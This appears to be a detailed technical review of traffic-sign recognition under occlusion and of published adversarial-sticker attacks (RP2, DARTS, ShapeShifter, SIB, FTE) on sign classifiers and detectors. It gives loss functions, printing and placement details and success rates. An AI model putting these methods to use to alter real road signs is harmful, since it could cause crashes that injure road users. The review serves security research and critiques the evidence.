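YOLO11x scored 95% on fully visible signs, so covering them lowered its score by 31 percentage points. It did particularly badly when more than 50–60% of the sign was hidden.

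The scores in the last two rows may be too high. The paper presents them as results for partly covered signs, but its abstract suggests that the test images included visible signs too. It also doesn't say whether photos of the same physical sign could appear in both training and testing, which would make the test easier. Some of the tests may have used only 48 images, since the unrounded scores for EfficientNetB0 and ResNet, 56.25% and 52.08%, match 27/48 and 25/48. Each score would then have a margin of error of about 14 points.

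Noe, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, controlled the covered share more carefully. They took 30 UK signs and covered each one either with a rectangle in a random position or from the bottom upwards. Four systems built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024 that accepts images, then had to explain each sign. One automated judge graded the explanation from 0 to 10, and another decided whether it meant the same as a reference text. The published counts give these results for all four systems together:

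| Share covered | Answers graded above 7 | Graded above 7 and equivalent to the reference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 60% | 47% |
| 20% | 44% | 30% |
| 30% | 39% | 28% |
| 50% | 28% | 21% |
| 70% | 8% | 3% |
| 80% | 9% | 4% |
| 90% | 5% | 2% |

The results collapsed somewhere between 50% and 70% coverage, around the level at which YOLO11x also did badly. Covering a sign from the bottom reduced the grades more gradually, because the most informative text and symbols tended to be near the top.

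These systems often failed even on clean signs, and one weak design with several cooperating agents lowered the average. Many UK signs also can't be understood without their text or symbol, while a stop sign has its own shape. The figures therefore probably understate how well the systems would recognize a partly covered stop sign. More generally, answers that looked good became less reliable as more of the sign was covered. Among answers graded above 7, the stricter judge rejected 22% for clean signs but 54–63% for signs at least 70% covered.

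Results for stop signs specifically are older and less precise. Riya, Hoque and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Real-Life Traffic Sign Alteration on YOLOv7*, put snow-like patches on pictures of stop signs. The detector's confidence fell as the patches covered more of the sign. It missed the sign when snow hid the top of the octagon, even if the snow covered relatively little of the face. The same amount of snow at the bottom didn't have this effect. The detector's initial accuracy test included only nine stop signs, so the finding needs repeating on a current model, especially as snow can easily collect along a sign's top edge.

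Good performance in snowy weather doesn't show that a system can read snow-covered signs. Lazar and colleagues report that their full system, which combines the camera with lidar (a laser scanner), missed 0.27% of signs in heavy snow and 0.52% in clear weather. They attribute the lower miss rate in snow to slower driving, which gives the system more frames of each sign. The snow figure covers every sign on a snowy drive, without separating signs with snow on their faces from clean ones.

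An obstruction on the camera lens can harm recognition as much as one on the sign. *Traffic Sign Detection under Challenging Conditions* (2019) found that simulated dirt on the lens could halve detection performance, whereas shadows reduced it by 16%. According to *Road Infrastructure Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2026), researchers now test robustness to occlusion, rain, fog and blur on benchmarks such as CURE-TSR and CURE-TSD. A single score averaged across all these conditions would be a poor measure of how well a system recognizes a sign behind a tree.

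### Which parts of the sign the models use

A driver can recognise a stop sign by its octagonal outline, red colour, lettering, pole and position at a junction. Partial covering rarely hides all of these. Snow across the middle leaves the outline visible, fading leaves the outline and usually the word, and a branch over one side leaves part of the outline, colour and lettering. The pole and the junction are nearly always visible, but they help only if the model uses them.

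Riya and colleagues tested some of these cues by changing them. Their detector reported a green octagon with the word "STOP" as a stop sign with more than 80% confidence, and did the same for a red octagon with "KFC" on it, so neither the red colour nor the right word was essential. Colour still had some influence, since confidence dropped most when the researchers removed nearly all the red from the image. The detector also found signs printed on people's clothes, so it didn't need a pole or a junction.

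These results suggest that the detector relied mainly on the sign's outline, which would explain why hiding the top edge reduced detection so much. In contrast, the 2017 visibility formula gives a patch over the letters a worse score than an equal patch at the edge. But the detector had to distinguish only four classes (stop signs, speed limits, pedestrian crossings and traffic lights), so it had little need to learn the lettering. A model with hundreds of classes may behave differently.

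Models can also differ in how much they rely on colour. *Traffic Sign Detection under Challenging Conditions* compared two leading algorithms and found that one depended significantly on colour and the other much less. Fading would probably affect the first algorithm more. A tester therefore has to repeat the cue tests for each model, for example with a grey octagon, a red circle marked "STOP" and a blank red octagon.

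Another approach is to estimate which pixels influenced the result. Sielemann, Loercher and colleagues (2025) did this in *Synset Signset Germany* for a classifier trained on GTSRB. They used computer-generated images, so they knew exactly which pixels belonged to the sign. The sign accounted for 74% of the positive influence in sharp images and 58% in images with strong motion blur. The classifier may have relied more on the background when the sign was harder to read, but such estimates are noisy and don't prove that the background changed any answers.

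### Comparison with human readers

There is little direct evidence for the common claim that people read covered signs much better than cameras do. Etim argues that drivers can ignore snow patches that confuse a classifier, but doesn't report a test on drivers. The best-known comparison between people and models used ordinary GTSRB images. Sielemann and colleagues point out that a neural network had half the human error rate on those images in 2012, but that result doesn't show whether people or models do better when half the sign is covered.

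A fair comparison also has to account for eyesight. A person with normal vision can distinguish details about one arcminute (a sixtieth of a degree) apart. At 40 metres, the 0.76-metre sign spans about 65 arcminutes but only 38 pixels in the example camera's image, so the driver sees about 1.7 times as much detail in each direction. Researchers could compare recognition alone by showing people the camera's images, and compare the driver with the whole camera system by showing people the real street.

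### Training on covered signs

Models trained on clean signs do badly on covered ones, so the obvious remedy is to add covered signs to the training data. The easiest way is to draw the coverings by computer. Gimaletdinova and colleagues pasted squares, stripes and other objects onto pictures of visible signs, but the two models trained on these pictures scored only 55–82% on real covered signs. The bottom of that range is below the 64% that YOLO11x scored without simulated coverings. The paper gives one range for both models, so it's unclear how much either gained, if anything.

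A likely reason is that a model can learn to handle neat squares without learning to handle leaves. Sielemann and colleagues trained an image generator on more than 200 worn signs, then used it to add realistic dirt, scratches and the remains of old stickers to their synthetic signs. A classifier trained only on these images scored 98.3% on real GTSRB images, versus 76.4% for one trained on an older synthetic dataset. The two datasets differ in much more than dirt, and GTSRB isn't a test of covered signs, so the 22-point gap doesn't measure the benefit of simulated wear. The generator doesn't distinguish between types of dirt, and the team wants to add more objects that block the view.

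A developer can test whether training on simulated coverings helps with unfamiliar ones by leaving one material out of the training images. For example, these might include leaves, dirt and stickers, with snow only in the test. If the model does well on simulated leaves but badly on simulated snow, it has learned the particular coverings in its training set. The final test still needs real covered signs, because simulated snow may share features with simulated leaves that real snow lacks.

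Tesla used its customers' cars to collect real examples of partly covered stop signs. *Tracking the Elusive Stop Sign*, a news summary, outlines the method, which Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, described at a conference in February 2020. Engineers noticed that the system struggled with stop signs behind foliage, partly because the boxes around them flickered from frame to frame. They trained a model to find covered stop signs using images they already had, sent it to the cars, and had the cars send back similar images. The engineers used the tens of thousands of examples this produced to improve recognition.

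The method avoids the artificial look of pasted squares, and few other developers had so many cars on the road. However, the cars send back only what the first model finds. If that model misses a sign completely because ivy covers the top of the octagon, the image never reaches the training set, although the system may need examples like it. Developers can look for such gaps by checking places where other cars have already recorded a stop sign. The summary includes no accuracy figures from before or after the retraining.

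## Testing a sign classifier with adversarial stickers

The best-known sticker test of a sign classifier uses Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2), a method for computing a pattern that makes a classifier output a chosen wrong label. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models* (Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method, and Eykholt and colleagues published the paper's final version at a computer vision conference in 2018. In the main experiment, black and white stickers made a classifier label a real stop sign as a speed limit sign.

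### How RP2 computes the pattern

The attacker needs a classifier f, a target label y* and a set of images x₁ to xₙ that show the sign under different conditions. RP2 searches for the pattern δ that makes this sum as small as possible:

λ‖M·δ‖ + NPS(M·δ) + (1/n) Σᵢ J(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), y*)

M is a mask, a grid of ones and zeros laid over the image. Multiplying the pattern δ by M removes it wherever the mask is zero, so the attacker can confine the pattern to the sign's face or to a few rectangles on it. Many earlier attacks also changed the background, which a sticker on the sign can't do.

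The first term, ‖M·δ‖, measures the size of the change, and λ sets its weight. A large λ gives a faint pattern that people may overlook, while a small λ allows strong colours, which suits stickers meant to look like graffiti.

NPS is the non-printability score, a penalty for colours that the printer can't produce. For each colour in the pattern, RP2 multiplies together its differences from every printable colour. The product is zero if the colour is printable, because one of the differences is zero. Suppose a printer has only three shades, 0, 0.5 and 1. A pattern colour of 0.5 has no penalty, while 0.75 has a penalty of 0.75 × 0.25 × 0.25, or about 0.05. The score is the sum of these penalties over the whole pattern.

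The last term pushes the classifier's output towards y*, because the loss J is low when the output is close to y*. Tᵢ shifts, rotates and scales the pattern so that it lies on the sign in image i as a real print would. RP2 averages the loss over the images, which include photographs of the real sign from various distances and angles, and synthetic versions with different crops, brightness and geometry. Evtimov and colleagues used 34 photographs for one of their attacks.

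### Why the average over views matters

A pattern computed for a single photograph can exploit details that disappear when the camera moves. LISA-CNN, the main classifier in the study, receives images of 32 by 32 pixels, so each pixel covers about 2.4 cm of a 76 cm stop sign. Black and white stripes 1 cm wide would turn grey in such an image because each pixel mixes several stripes. A rectangle 15 cm wide is about six pixels across and remains a dark or light block when the image is slightly blurred or shifted.

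Averaging the loss across views leads RP2 to favour blocks of this kind. If darkening one spot lowers the loss by 0.4 in one view and raises it by 0.4 in another, the effects cancel and the average doesn't improve. If darkening a second spot lowers the loss by only 0.1 but does so in every view, the average falls, so RP2 darkens that spot.

The pattern can still fail in views unlike those used to compute it. Evtimov and colleagues computed their stickers for distances of more than 5 feet, and in the driving tests the classifiers recognised the stop sign again when the camera came closer than that.

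The classifier's fixed input size also helps the attacker. The software resizes every crop to 32 by 32 pixels, whether the sign is 2 metres away or 12. With the 2,000-pixel focal length from the earlier example, a 76 cm sign is more than 32 pixels wide at distances below about 47 metres, so the classifier receives roughly the same amount of detail across that range. Distance affects a detector much more, because it has to find the sign at whatever size it appears in the frame.

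### Finding where to put the stickers

The team's first stickers spelled "LOVE HATE" in letters that resembled ordinary graffiti, and they worked only some of the time. The researchers suspected that the letters missed the parts of the sign that most influenced the classifier. To find those parts, they ran RP2 with a mask over the whole sign and the L1 norm as the size penalty.

The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes to all the pixels, whereas the more usual L2 norm is the square root of the sum of their squares. Changing four pixels by 1 each gives an L1 norm of 4 and an L2 norm of 2, while changing one pixel by 4 gives 4 under both. An L2 penalty is therefore smaller when the same total change is spread over many pixels. An L1 penalty depends only on the total, so RP2 can concentrate the change wherever each unit has the most effect. The resulting pattern was sparse, with most of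 the change in a few small regions. The team covered those regions with rectangular masks and ran RP2 again to compute the final stickers.

The sparse pattern shows where changes to the sign most easily shift LISA-CNN's output from "stop" towards the chosen label. It is weaker evidence of which parts the classifier uses to recognise a stop sign, because a different target label could produce a different pattern. To find out whether the classifier relies on those regions, a tester would have to cover them with a neutral colour and see whether it still outputs "stop".

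For LISA-CNN, the final stickers were solid black and white rectangles, which the team adjusted by hand. White on ordinary paper looked too dark to the camera, so the team switched to photo paper. They also made the stickers larger than the computed ones, because shrinking the image blended the stickers' edges with the surrounding red.

### Results on the stop sign

The team tested two classifiers. LISA-CNN labelled 17 types of US sign and had a test accuracy of 91%. GTSRB-CNN used the German dataset, but with US stop signs in place of the German ones, and had a test accuracy of 95.7%.

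For the lab test, the researchers photographed each altered sign from 15 positions, at seven distances between 5 and 40 feet and at angles of up to 60 degrees. For the drive-by test, they filmed from a car that started about 250 feet away and travelled at up to 20 mph. They recorded two approaches for each alteration and classified every tenth frame.

| Classifier | Alteration | Target label | Lab images | Drive-by frames |
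| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LISA-CNN | Black and white rectangles on a stop sign | Speed Limit 45 | 15 of 15 (100%) | 28 of 33 (84.8%) |
| LISA-CNN | "LOVE HATE" stickers on a stop sign | Speed Limit 45 | 10 of 15 (67%) | Not reported |
| LISA-CNN | Poster of a slightly altered stop sign | Speed Limit 45 | 15 of 15 (100%) | 37 of 37 (100%) |
| LISA-CNN | Poster of a right-turn sign with an altered arrow | Stop | 11 of 15 (73%) | Not reported |
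| GTSRB-CNN | Black and white rectangles on a stop sign | Speed Limit 80 | 12 of 15 (80%) | 28 of 32 (87.5%) |

Both classifiers did well on clean signs. LISA-CNN recognised the clean stop sign from every lab position and in every sampled drive-by frame. In the later tests, by contrast, the detectors were already failing on the clean sign at long range.

The drive-by percentages slightly understate the danger to a car. With the rectangles, the classifiers output "stop" again when the car was within about 5 feet of the sign, too late to brake. A system that took a majority vote over the frames would have classified the sign as a speed limit sign.

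LISA-CNN was much less confident about the altered sign than the clean one. With the rectangles, it gave "Speed Limit 45" an average confidence of 0.62, compared with 0.97 for "stop" on the clean sign. At 5 feet and 45 degrees, the wrong label scored only slightly higher than the next one, 0.37 to 0.31. A system that discarded labels with a confidence below 0.7 would have rejected 10 of the 15 wrong answers. In those images, it would have avoided reporting a false speed limit but still missed the stop sign. The same threshold would have rejected every "stop" label for the right-turn poster, because none scored above 0.52.

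GTSRB-CNN's wrong answers had higher confidence scores, with 11 of its 12 "Speed Limit 80" answers scoring above 0.7. It classified two of the other three images correctly and the third as "keep right".

### What the study leaves open

The researchers filmed with a smartphone in a mostly empty car park while a colleague held the sign. No car read the sign or reacted to it. Some press coverage claimed far more than they had tested, including SC Media's *Subtle manipulation of street signs can fool self-driving cars*, which reported that they had tricked self-driving cars.

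The classifiers were also small research models. LISA-CNN has three convolutional layers, which look for local visual patterns, and one layer that combines them. The researchers trained it themselves because they knew of no public classifier for US signs. The RP2 attacks were white-box, meaning the researchers had full access to both models. They left open whether the stickers would fool a model they couldn't inspect.

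Before classifying an image, the researchers cropped it by hand to match the images they had used to compute the pattern. They later repeated the test with the rectangles using partly random crops that kept most of the sign in view:

| Classifier | Target label | Any wrong label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LISA-CNN | 70% | 90% |
| GTSRB-CNN | 60% | 100% |

Looser cropping made it harder for an attacker to choose which wrong label the classifiers gave, but the classifiers still failed to recognise the stop sign in at least 90% of the images. The second column matters more for a car, since any wrong label can make it miss the stop sign.

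Another weakness is that the 33 frames for LISA-CNN came from only two drives past the same stickers. Even if the attack succeeded on both drives, its true success rate per drive could be as low as about 22%, at 95% confidence. Other researchers later used RP2 against detectors and production cars, with quite different results.

### Would plain stickers have the same effect?

Stickers cover part of the sign, and a classifier may fail for that reason alone. The natural control is to put blank stickers of the same size on the same sign and photograph it from the same positions. Eykholt and colleagues compared the stickered sign only with a clean one, so their success rates combine the effect of the stickers' computed design with the effect of covering part of the sign.

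With the rectangles on the stop sign, LISA-CNN labeled it "Speed Limit 45" from all 15 positions, which is some evidence that the computation mattered. Only 114 of the 4,083 training images had that label, so it's an unlikely default for a classifier that fails to recognize a sign, and random covering probably wouldn't produce it so consistently. But random covering might still produce some wrong label quite often, and any wrong label means the classifier has missed the stop sign.

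The "LOVE HATE" stickers provide a partial comparison. They caused some error in 11 of the 15 lab images, while the better-placed rectangles caused some error in all 15. However, RP2 also computed the colours of the letters, and the two designs differed in shape and area.

In *Adversarial Universal Stickers*, Etim and Szefer (2025) came closer to testing blank stickers. They pasted one or two plain black or white rectangles onto Street View images of a stop sign, a yield sign and a merge sign, then classified the results with LISA-CNN. Each side of a rectangle ranged from 5% to 50% of the sign's size. For each size, they searched for the single position that gave the highest average confidence in wrong labels across all three signs.

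They nearly always found one. The best single black rectangle measured 40% by 50% of the sign and produced wrong labels with an average confidence of more than 80%. The best single white one averaged about 42%. The most common wrong label was "pedestrian crossing", which LISA-CNN had also output for a stop sign with a maple leaf on it in Etim's earlier study. The classifier may tend to output that label when something covers part of a sign.

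This shows that a well-placed plain rectangle can fool LISA-CNN, at least in an edited image. The search kept only the best positions, so it doesn't supply the missing control. A better experiment would put RP2's rectangles at 100 random positions on a real stop sign to test how much position matters, then put plain grey rectangles of the same size at the computed positions to test how much colour matters. If the random rectangles fooled the classifier about as often as the computed ones, the main problem would be poor handling of partly covered signs, and a maker could start by training on more of them.

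### Altered logos and signs that change with the viewing angle

A sign classifier labels every crop as some sign. In *DARTS* (Deceiving Autonomous Cars with Toxic Signs), Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues (2018) used this to make harmless-looking objects register as traffic signs.

The recognition system first detected circles in the frame, then classified each one with a network that was trained on GTSRB and had 98.5% accuracy. Ordinary logos caused few problems because the network's labels for them had low confidence and changed with the viewing angle, so the system could discard them. An attacker therefore had to make the network give the same label with high confidence across viewing angles.

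Like RP2, the method averages over many views, but it starts from a single image and creates the views by changing perspective, brightness and size. It replaces the loss J with

F = max(highest other score − target score, −K)

The scores are the classifier's raw outputs before it converts them into probabilities. F falls as the target label's score rises relative to the highest other score, and stops falling once the target's score is higher by K. A larger K therefore requires a more confident mistake. The method also stops favoring smaller changes below a minimum size, because very faint patterns can disappear in printing.

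In computer tests, the classifier gave the intended label to 86% of 140 altered logos, and to 65% of their images after random changes of view. The team also made custom signs by putting a computed pattern inside shapes such as hearts, stars or words on a plain coloured disc.

For the road test, they printed 30-inch posters and drove towards them from about 25 metres away at 16 km/h, processing every fifth frame. They used two posters of each kind and made three runs per poster. The white-box figures below are averages over both posters. The transfer figures come from running the same videos through a second GTSRB classifier and cover only the best poster of each kind.

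| Poster | White-box, road | Transfer, road (best poster) | Transfer, on the computer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Altered traffic sign | 92.8% | 96.7% | 7.1% |
| Altered logo | 52.5% | 32.7% | 14.3% |
| Custom sign | 96.5% | 97.7% | 3.3% |

The high transfer rates on the road mostly result from selection. The last column includes all the patterns, and few of them worked on the second classifier, though an attacker who can test many patterns may find one that does. Both classifiers were also trained on the same dataset, so patterns transfer between them more easily than they would to the classifier in an unknown car.

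The road percentages also count only frames in which the system found the poster. If it found a poster in 10 of 30 frames and mislabelled it in 9 of those 10, the score would be 90%, although the false sign appeared in only 30% of frames. Even 30% might be enough for an appearing attack to work on a car with sign memory. The road results are weak evidence about altered stop signs, because the detector looked for circles and the altered traffic signs were speed limit signs.

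The team also examined adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training data. In computer tests, it cut the success rate of altered traffic signs from 54% to 2.5% and that of altered logos from 86% to 11%. The training examples were all traffic signs, which may be why altered logos still succeeded more often.

The other method in *DARTS* needs no knowledge of the classifier. A lenticular print combines strips of two pictures behind a sheet of narrow lenses, so that each picture is visible from a different angle. In principle, a driver could see a harmless sign while the camera records a dangerous one. Sitawarin and colleagues made three such prints, including one that changed between "speed limit 60" and "no passing", and photographed them indoors from 1.9 metres away with the camera at three heights. The system correctly labelled the sign visible to the camera in each view.

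This attack is much harder on a road because the driver and the camera see the sign from nearly the same angle until they are very close to it. With the team's lenses, their lines of sight had to differ by at least 12.5 degrees for them to see different pictures. If the camera is half a metre from the driver's eyes, the difference is that large only within about 2.3 metres of the sign. At 20 metres it is 1.4 degrees, so both would see the same picture. A lens with a much narrower viewing angle could show them different pictures at that distance, but the picture might then change several times during the approach.

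### What later classifier tests changed

Later researchers changed the attacker's goal, the set of views and the classifiers. *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (2019) repeated the sticker attack on 40 LISA stop signs and counted any wrong label as a success, which fits the risk of a missed stop better than counting only a label chosen by the attacker. *Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2023), a survey, describes how Morgulis and colleagues followed up *DARTS* by drawing new random views at every step of the calculation to avoid fitting the pattern to a fixed set. *Redesigning Traffic Signs to Mitigate Machine-Learning Patch Attacks* (2024) changed the symbols and colours of signs to make them harder to attack, and tested the new designs using an RP2 variant with stickers on about 5% of the image.

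Some recent work tests digital attacks instead of physical stickers. Tadessa, Iyangar and Chowdhury (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classification*, trained a network on all 47 LISA sign types and attacked it with two standard methods. The fast gradient sign method changes every pixel by a small fixed amount in the direction that increases the classifier's error. Projected gradient descent repeats this in smaller steps. Accuracy fell sharply as the permitted change grew. These attacks need access to the image inside the computer, and as Evtimov and colleagues pointed out, someone with that access could replace the whole image. The results are therefore of little use for predicting what a sticker would do.

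*Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports the most recent physical test, which used newer and larger classifiers. The researchers stuck two printed RP2 bars on a real "Speed Limit 35" sign, covering about 19% of it. They photographed the sign from four distances between 0.76 and 4.58 metres and classified each photo with four networks. Two were ResNets, which have many more convolutional layers than LISA-CNN, and two were transformers, which can directly compare parts of an image that are far apart.

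The standard versions of these networks misread the sign in 10 of 16 cases. The researchers had computed the bars on other models, making this a transfer attack, so RP2 patterns can still cause errors in newer networks that the attacker hasn't used. But the rate is uncertain. Even if the 16 cases were independent, the true rate could be anywhere between about 35% and 85%, and they weren't independent, since the four networks classified the same four photos. Bars over a fifth of a speed limit sign may also hide parts of its digits, so a test with plain bars is needed here as well. The farthest photo was taken less than 5 metres from the sign, which is too close for a car at 35 mph to stop in time.

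## Testing detectors and language-based driving models

RP2's stickers fooled classifiers that received the sign already cropped. In 2017, Jiajun Lu, Hussein Sibai, Evan Fabry and David Forsyth of the University of Illinois objected that a car needs a detector, and that the altered stop signs known at the time didn't fool detectors from a moving camera. They were right about those signs, but by 2019 several teams had made signs that detectors missed, mostly by changing a large part of the sign's face.

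### The objection

In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) cropped stop signs from 100 photos and altered them to keep YOLO from detecting them. They used three standard methods: the fast gradient sign method, a version that repeats it in small steps, and L-BFGS, an optimiser that usually finds smaller changes. They printed the altered signs on A4 paper and photographed them from two distances.

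| Print | Detected from 0.5 m | Detected from 1.5 m |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unaltered | 65% | 28% |
| Fast gradient sign | 57% | 29% |
| Repeated small steps | 29% | 27% |
| L-BFGS | 34% | 33% |

Two of the methods roughly halved detection at 0.5 metres, but none reduced it noticeably at 1.5 metres, where the camera could no longer resolve the fine patterns. The team also fixed larger prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it with YOLO running at two frames a second. In one case YOLO reported a sports ball for two frames, but otherwise it did about as well on the altered prints as on the unaltered ones. The team concluded that a majority vote over recent frames would protect a car.

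The result at 1.5 metres is weaker than it looks because YOLO missed 72% of the unaltered prints, which left few detections for the attack to remove. Distance can't be the only reason for those misses, since an A4 print at 1.5 metres looks about as large as a 76 cm sign at 5 metres. Many of the original photos showed distant signs, so the prints were probably blurred to begin with. The team also computed each pattern for a single photo, without averaging over many views as RP2 does, and acknowledged that their method wasted effort on outputs unrelated to the stop sign.

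RP2 was a better test of the objection, so the same group ran YOLO and Faster R-CNN on the photos and videos from that study. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) report that both detectors found every altered stop sign in the photos, and found those in the videos about as well as real ones. The paper gives no frame counts because the group thought the result too clear to need statistics. The group claimed only that nobody had yet shown a printed sign that fooled a detector, not that detectors were immune.

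### Why a detector is harder to fool

A classifier gives one answer for each crop. YOLO v2 divides the frame into 19 × 19 cells and predicts five boxes in each, or 1,805 boxes in total. A common version of YOLO v5 predicts 25,200. Each box gets a score:

score = P(the box contains an object) × P(the object is a stop sign)

The software keeps boxes that score above the threshold, and several boxes usually overlap the sign. If a sticker lowers the scores of nine out of ten overlapping boxes below the threshold, the software still detects the stop sign from the tenth.

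The boxes are also imprecise. Testers usually count a box as correct if its intersection over union is at least 0.5, meaning that the area it shares with the true box is at least half the total area the two cover. A box of the right size shifted sideways by a fraction s of its width has an intersection over union of (1 − s)/(1 + s), so it can be off by up to a third of its width and still count as correct. Lu and colleagues suspected that such shifts disrupt an adversarial pattern. But shifts alone probably don't explain the difference, because RP2's stickers still made classifiers fail in at least 90% of images when the team used partly random crops.

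Changing scale also makes the attack harder. A sign's image becomes eight times wider as the car approaches from 40 metres to 5 metres, and the pattern has to work at all of these sizes.

A detector can also use the surroundings. In the first Illinois study, YOLO found 30% of the unaltered signs in the full photos but only 11% after cropping. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Seeing isn't Believing*, the paper behind the SIB attack, tested this with stickers on a real stop sign. These are the shares of frames in which the stickers hid the sign:

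| Detector | Indoors, no pole | Indoors, with pole | Outdoors, no pole | Outdoors, with pole |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| YOLO v3 | 100% | 92.4% | 76.6% | 53% |
| Faster R-CNN | 91.1% | 75.1% | 81% | 67% |

A test with a bare sign in a laboratory can therefore greatly exaggerate the danger on a street.

A detector is in one respect easier to attack than a classifier. The attacker can hide a stop sign from it just by lowering the stop-sign scores below the detection threshold, whereas fooling a classifier requires making some other label score higher than "stop".

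### Printing a new face for the sign

Three of the four objectors soon produced a counterexample themselves. Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, computed a pattern T for the whole face of a stop sign, using frames from 12 videos of a camera approaching real signs. They searched for the pattern with the lowest value of

Φ(T) = (1/N) Σᵢ meanᵦ φ(b)

where φ(b) is Faster R-CNN's stop-sign score for box b. The mean covers the stop-sign boxes in frame i, and the sum covers all N frames. Each step changed the pixels by the smallest amount that an image file can store, so the search took hundreds or thousands of steps.

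When the team pasted their first pattern into videos by computer, Faster R-CNN found the sign in 1 of 110 frames. They then printed it and stuck it over a real sign, and the detector found it in 65% of frames, compared with 58% for an ordinary sign nearby. A second pattern did little better in print. Only a third, with much more extreme colours, had a clear effect. Adding up the published counts for that pattern gives these detection rates:

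| Distance | Ordinary sign, Faster R-CNN | Altered sign, Faster R-CNN | Altered sign, YOLO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Far | 56% | 16% | 30% |
| Medium | 78% | 16% | 67% |
| Near | 91% | 81% | 64% |

The ordinary sign was 20 inches wide and the altered one 30 inches, so the table probably understates the pattern's effect. But much of the effect depended on the background. Against trees, the detection rate was 92% for the ordinary sign and 17% for the altered one. Against the sky, the rates were 63% and 49%. The team suggested that the altered sign may have had poor contrast with the trees, in which case it would have worked partly as camouflage.

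*ShapeShifter* (2018) gave a much clearer result, also with Faster R-CNN. The attack has to change the label in every proposed region that covers the sign. The researchers minimised

(1/m) Σᵢ L(F(rᵢ), y′) + c‖x′ − x‖²

averaged over random backgrounds and views. F(rᵢ) is the detector's output for region rᵢ, m is the number of regions, and the loss L is low when the output is close to the chosen wrong label y′. The second term keeps the altered sign x′ similar to the original x, and a smaller c allows stronger colours. The researchers changed only the red part of the face, so that people could still read the white letters.

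Strong colours were again more effective. In 15 indoor photos taken from 5 to 40 feet away, the three strongest patterns prevented a correct detection in 73–93% of cases, compared with 13–53% for three fainter versions. The researchers then put each strong pattern beside a real stop sign in a car park and drove towards the pair from about 200 feet away at 5 to 15 mph.

| Wrong label sought | Frames | Detected as a stop sign | Detected as something else | Not detected |
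| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person | 405 | 1 | 190 | 214 |
| Sports ball | 445 | 0 | 161 | 284 |
| Any | 367 | 0 | 6 | 361 |

Faster R-CNN detected the real sign in every frame. Both signs were in the same light and at nearly the same distance, so the pattern must have caused the misses. This refutes the general claim that a changing view protects a detector, at least when the attacker has the model.

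The patterns were much less effective on other models. The researchers ran the indoor photos through seven other detectors, also trained on COCO. The "person" pattern hid the stop sign in 43% of these tests and the "sports ball" pattern in 29%. The third pattern hid it in only 3%, although it had hidden the sign in every frame of the white-box drive-by test.

### Stickers on a real sign

A full-size print is conspicuous and awkward to put up. Lu, Sibai and Fabry had tried small stickers as well, but these worked only occasionally, on distant signs in edited images. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, got better results by adapting RP2 to YOLO v2. They replaced the classifier loss with

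J = max P(s, b, stop sign)

which is the highest stop-sign probability in any box b of any cell s. If the highest value is below the threshold, all the others are too. They also moved and rotated the sign at random during the calculation, because their early patterns failed whenever the sign wasn't in its original place in the image.

They also replaced the size penalty with total variation, the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. A row of pixels with values 0, 1, 0, 1 has a total variation of 3, while 0, 0, 1, 1 has a total variation of 1. The penalty therefore favours solid blocks of colour, which a camera can record from farther away.

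The team tested a poster covering the whole sign and a pair of rectangular stickers at the top and bottom. They filmed from 30 feet (9 metres) until the sign left the picture, and counted the frames in which the detector missed it:

| Detector | Poster, indoors | Poster, outdoors | Stickers, indoors | Stickers, outdoors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| YOLO v2 (white-box) | 85.6% | 72.5% | 85.0% | 63.5% |
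| Faster R-CNN (transfer) | 85.9% | 40.2% | 58.9% | 18.9% |

The stickers transferred badly outdoors, even though the Faster R-CNN program kept only detections with at least 80% confidence, a high threshold that makes a sign easier to hide. The paper also reports no results for an unaltered sign, so the stickers may not have caused all of the misses. A distance of 9 metres is far too short for a normal stop from 35 mph.

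The SIB stickers worked from up to 25 metres. They covered 20–25% of a real stop sign, a size that Zhao and colleagues chose after computer tests in which the success rate rose to about 90% at 20% coverage and levelled off near 97% at 25%. Their loss for hiding the sign was

C + p + 0.1/D

where C is the confidence that the box contains an object, p is the stop-sign probability, and D measures how much the sticker changes the detector's internal features. Making D larger disturbs the early stages of processing as well as the final answer. With YOLO v3, this raised the average success rate from 53% to 60%.

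More realistic backgrounds helped three times as much. The team used an image search to find street scenes, then placed the sign beside the road at a plausible size and angle. Compared with random backgrounds, this raised the attack's success rate from 31% to 53% on YOLO v3 and from 43% to 67% on Faster R-CNN. The context that helps a detector find signs can therefore also help an attacker who accounts for it when computing the attack.

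The stickers worked best from far away and from the side. Their average success rate against YOLO v3 was 89% at 20–25 metres and 70% at 10–15 metres. By angle, it was 83% at 60 degrees and 60% from straight ahead. The straight-ahead figure is the most relevant to driving, because a car approaches a roadside sign at a narrow angle for most of the way. In road tests at 30 km/h, the stickers hid the sign from the detector in 72% of frames on a straight road and 60% during a left turn at a crossroads.

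How well the stickers transferred to other detectors depended strongly on the model used to compute them. Outdoors, stickers computed on Faster R-CNN hid the sign from other detectors in 58–78% of frames, while the rates for those computed on YOLO v3 were mostly below 20%. A tester who tries only one substitute model could easily underestimate the risk.

### Manufactured signs and the FTE attack

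Jia, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*, went back to replacing the whole sign, manufacturing signs to official specifications with patterns computed on YOLO v5. They first tested this attack, FTE, on a 40 km/h speed limit sign rather than a stop sign, because the car they also wanted to test recognised only speed limits.

The calculation selects the boxes that overlap the sign well and keeps the ten most confident. It then minimises the average of 1/(1 − P) over those ten, where P is the confidence that a box contains an object. A box with P = 0.9 adds 10 to the sum being averaged, one with P = 0.5 adds 2, and one with P = 0.1 adds 1.1, so the search concentrates on the boxes most likely to result in a detection. A penalty on the size of the change keeps the result similar to the original.

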